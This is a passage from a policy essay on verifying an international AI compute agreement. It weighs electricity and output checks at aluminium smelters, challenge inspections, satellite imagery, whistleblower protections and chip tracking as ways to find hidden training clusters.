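Scher and colleagues consider electricity data less sensitive than most intelligence and therefore easier to share. But in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on lessons from arms control, Daley (2026) argues that even narrow compliance data can reveal secrets when analysts combine them with satellite images, hiring records and publications, and that future software may extract more from the same files. States may respond by sharing less, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads the other side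 to demand more access.

Daley's remedy is to design monitoring so that inspectors can separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and so that the inspected state can verify what they collected and kept. This should be easier at a smelter than at a data centre, because inspectors need to know the tonnes produced and the megawatt-hours used, but not the price of the power or the names of customers. However, they would have to keep the figures for years, because a slow diversion shows up only in a long run of records.

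More detailed power readings would be more useful but also more intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a passive meter outside the chips can detect training in which many chips work in step, even when the operator hides it among the ordinary use of finished models. A similar meter on the cables to a smelter's other buildings might show that a load was a cluster rather than a furnace. It would probably work less well on the whole site's supply, where the potlines' load could mask the cluster's power pattern.

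The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for making private industry report to an international inspectorate. Its members declare civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors visit some of them. Scher and colleagues note that the United States made its companies comply through a 1998 law and Commerce Department regulations. But an AI agreement would need more precise declarations. For many ordinary chemical plants, the convention asks only for a range of annual output, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. A smelter that declared its output as a range that wide could hide a large diversion of electricity.

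Inspecting every smelter would be manageable. About 150 plants the size of the example could produce the world's 2025 output, and the true number of smelters is higher because many are smaller. If there were 200, and three inspectors spent five days at each twice a year, the visits would require about 30 full-time staff. By comparison, the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. Steel would take far more work, since TransitionZero's satellite estimates alone cover 345 plants and the accounts at integrated works are much harder to check.

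### What an alarm should trigger

Most alarms will probably have innocent causes, so the response should begin with questions and become more intrusive only if the answers fail to explain the gap:

1. The inspectorate compares the plant's meter with the grid company's and checks whether the plant counted some metal in the wrong month.
2. The operator gets perhaps two weeks to explain the gap and supply the potline's current and voltage records, the cell logs and the alumina stocks.
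3. If he cannot explain it, inspectors visit to test the meters, measure the stocks and follow the power cables to whatever they supply.
4. If he refuses the visit or keeps a building closed, the inspectorate demands a challenge inspection, which gives it access to a suspected site at short notice.

Scher and colleagues' draft allows 24 hours between requesting a challenge inspection and entering the site. During that time officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave. A cluster of 51,000 H100s, at eight per server, would fill more than 6,000 servers, so the operator would have little chance of removing it unseen.

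Inspectors should look for cooling equipment as well as chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents give off about 10 MW of heat but fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a building that small would be unusual. Smelters have cooling equipment of their own, so inspectors would need to ask what each unit cools.

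The draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, a hundred plants would be expected to produce 12 false alarms a year. If each one led to a challenge inspection, they would use up most of that limit.

A more serious problem is that every challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own smelters. An agreement that relied on the output check should allow a routine visit without a vote after any unexplained gap.

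Inspectors would also have to find the cluster in time. Treaty proposals usually limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four proposals, and Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed show how quickly a cluster the size of the example could reach them:

| Limit on one training run | Time for 100,000 H100-equivalents to reach it |
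|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (Scher and colleagues) | Under 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations (one other proposal) | 28 hours |
| 10²⁷ operations (two other proposals) | 117 days |

A monthly check could interrupt a run under the highest limit, but under the lower limits, the state would finish the run long before the check. The check might still deter the state, which would be unlikely to spend $3 billion on a cluster to use it for one afternoon. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on escalating consequences, such as stricter inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets.

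### Satellites, informants and chip tracking

| Method | Smallest cluster it might find | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | About 10 MW, if nobody hides it | A building where heavy power use and cooling look normal |
| Output check at the example smelter | About 42 MW, or 24 MW with a potline meter | A separate generator, or small clusters at many plants |
| Whistleblowers | No fixed size | A small, loyal staff |
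| Chip tracking | 16 H100-equivalents, under Scher and colleagues' rules | Chips sold before tracking began, or smuggled since |

The satellite figure comes from a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that the figure depends on this one analysis, which covered sites that nobody was trying to hide. They conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if there were deliberate concealment.

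Such concealment could happen at a smelter, which Koopmanschap and Barten name among the steady industrial loads that a 10 MW data centre could blend in with. The output check helps only with the larger clusters in their range, since a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would normally escape it too.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification and would use satellite images only as a supplement. Three of the layers are security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

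Smelter employees could be useful informants because cell crews would know that part of a potline was off, and accountants would know if the reported output was false. Scher and colleagues' draft would protect employees, contractors and suppliers who report hidden chips or false declarations, and offer them and their families asylum. Tip-offs exposed illegal Chinese steel mills that had avoided ordinary inspections, so protecting informants may improve the check more than better metering would.

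Chip tracking can cover far smaller clusters than any metal balance can. Sixteen H100s with their servers draw about 24 kW. Over a year, they use enough electricity to make 15 tonnes of aluminium, which the example smelter produces in about 16 minutes.

### Would the effort be better spent on chips?

Scher and Thiergart argue that an agreement would have to rely mostly on tracking chips. A state might pool many clusters of 5,000 H100s, each needing only about 6 MW by their estimate. Inspectors could instead follow new chips from fewer than 20 factories. The amount of computing that chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, computing that needs 100 MW today would need 39 MW in two years, just below the alarm level at the example smelter, and less than 10 MW in five.

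That decline matters less if chip tracking works. A state that could not get new chips would have to keep using the ones it had hidden, which would draw as much power as before. Better training methods would still let it do more with those chips, but would not make the cluster harder to detect.

There may be many such chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. If each used as much power as an H100, a million chips would need about 2 GW, including cooling. To keep every site below the 42 MW alarm level, a state would have to spread them over nearly 50 smelters the size of the example.

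Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that if inspectors track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. This makes the first search of each smelter more important than the monthly accounts that follow. The accounts would still guard against a state that kept its chips in a warehouse until the inspectors had gone. An inspectorate with little money should pay for chip tracking and the first searches, then add monthly accounts at smelters that already have reliable meters, and leave integrated steelworks until last.
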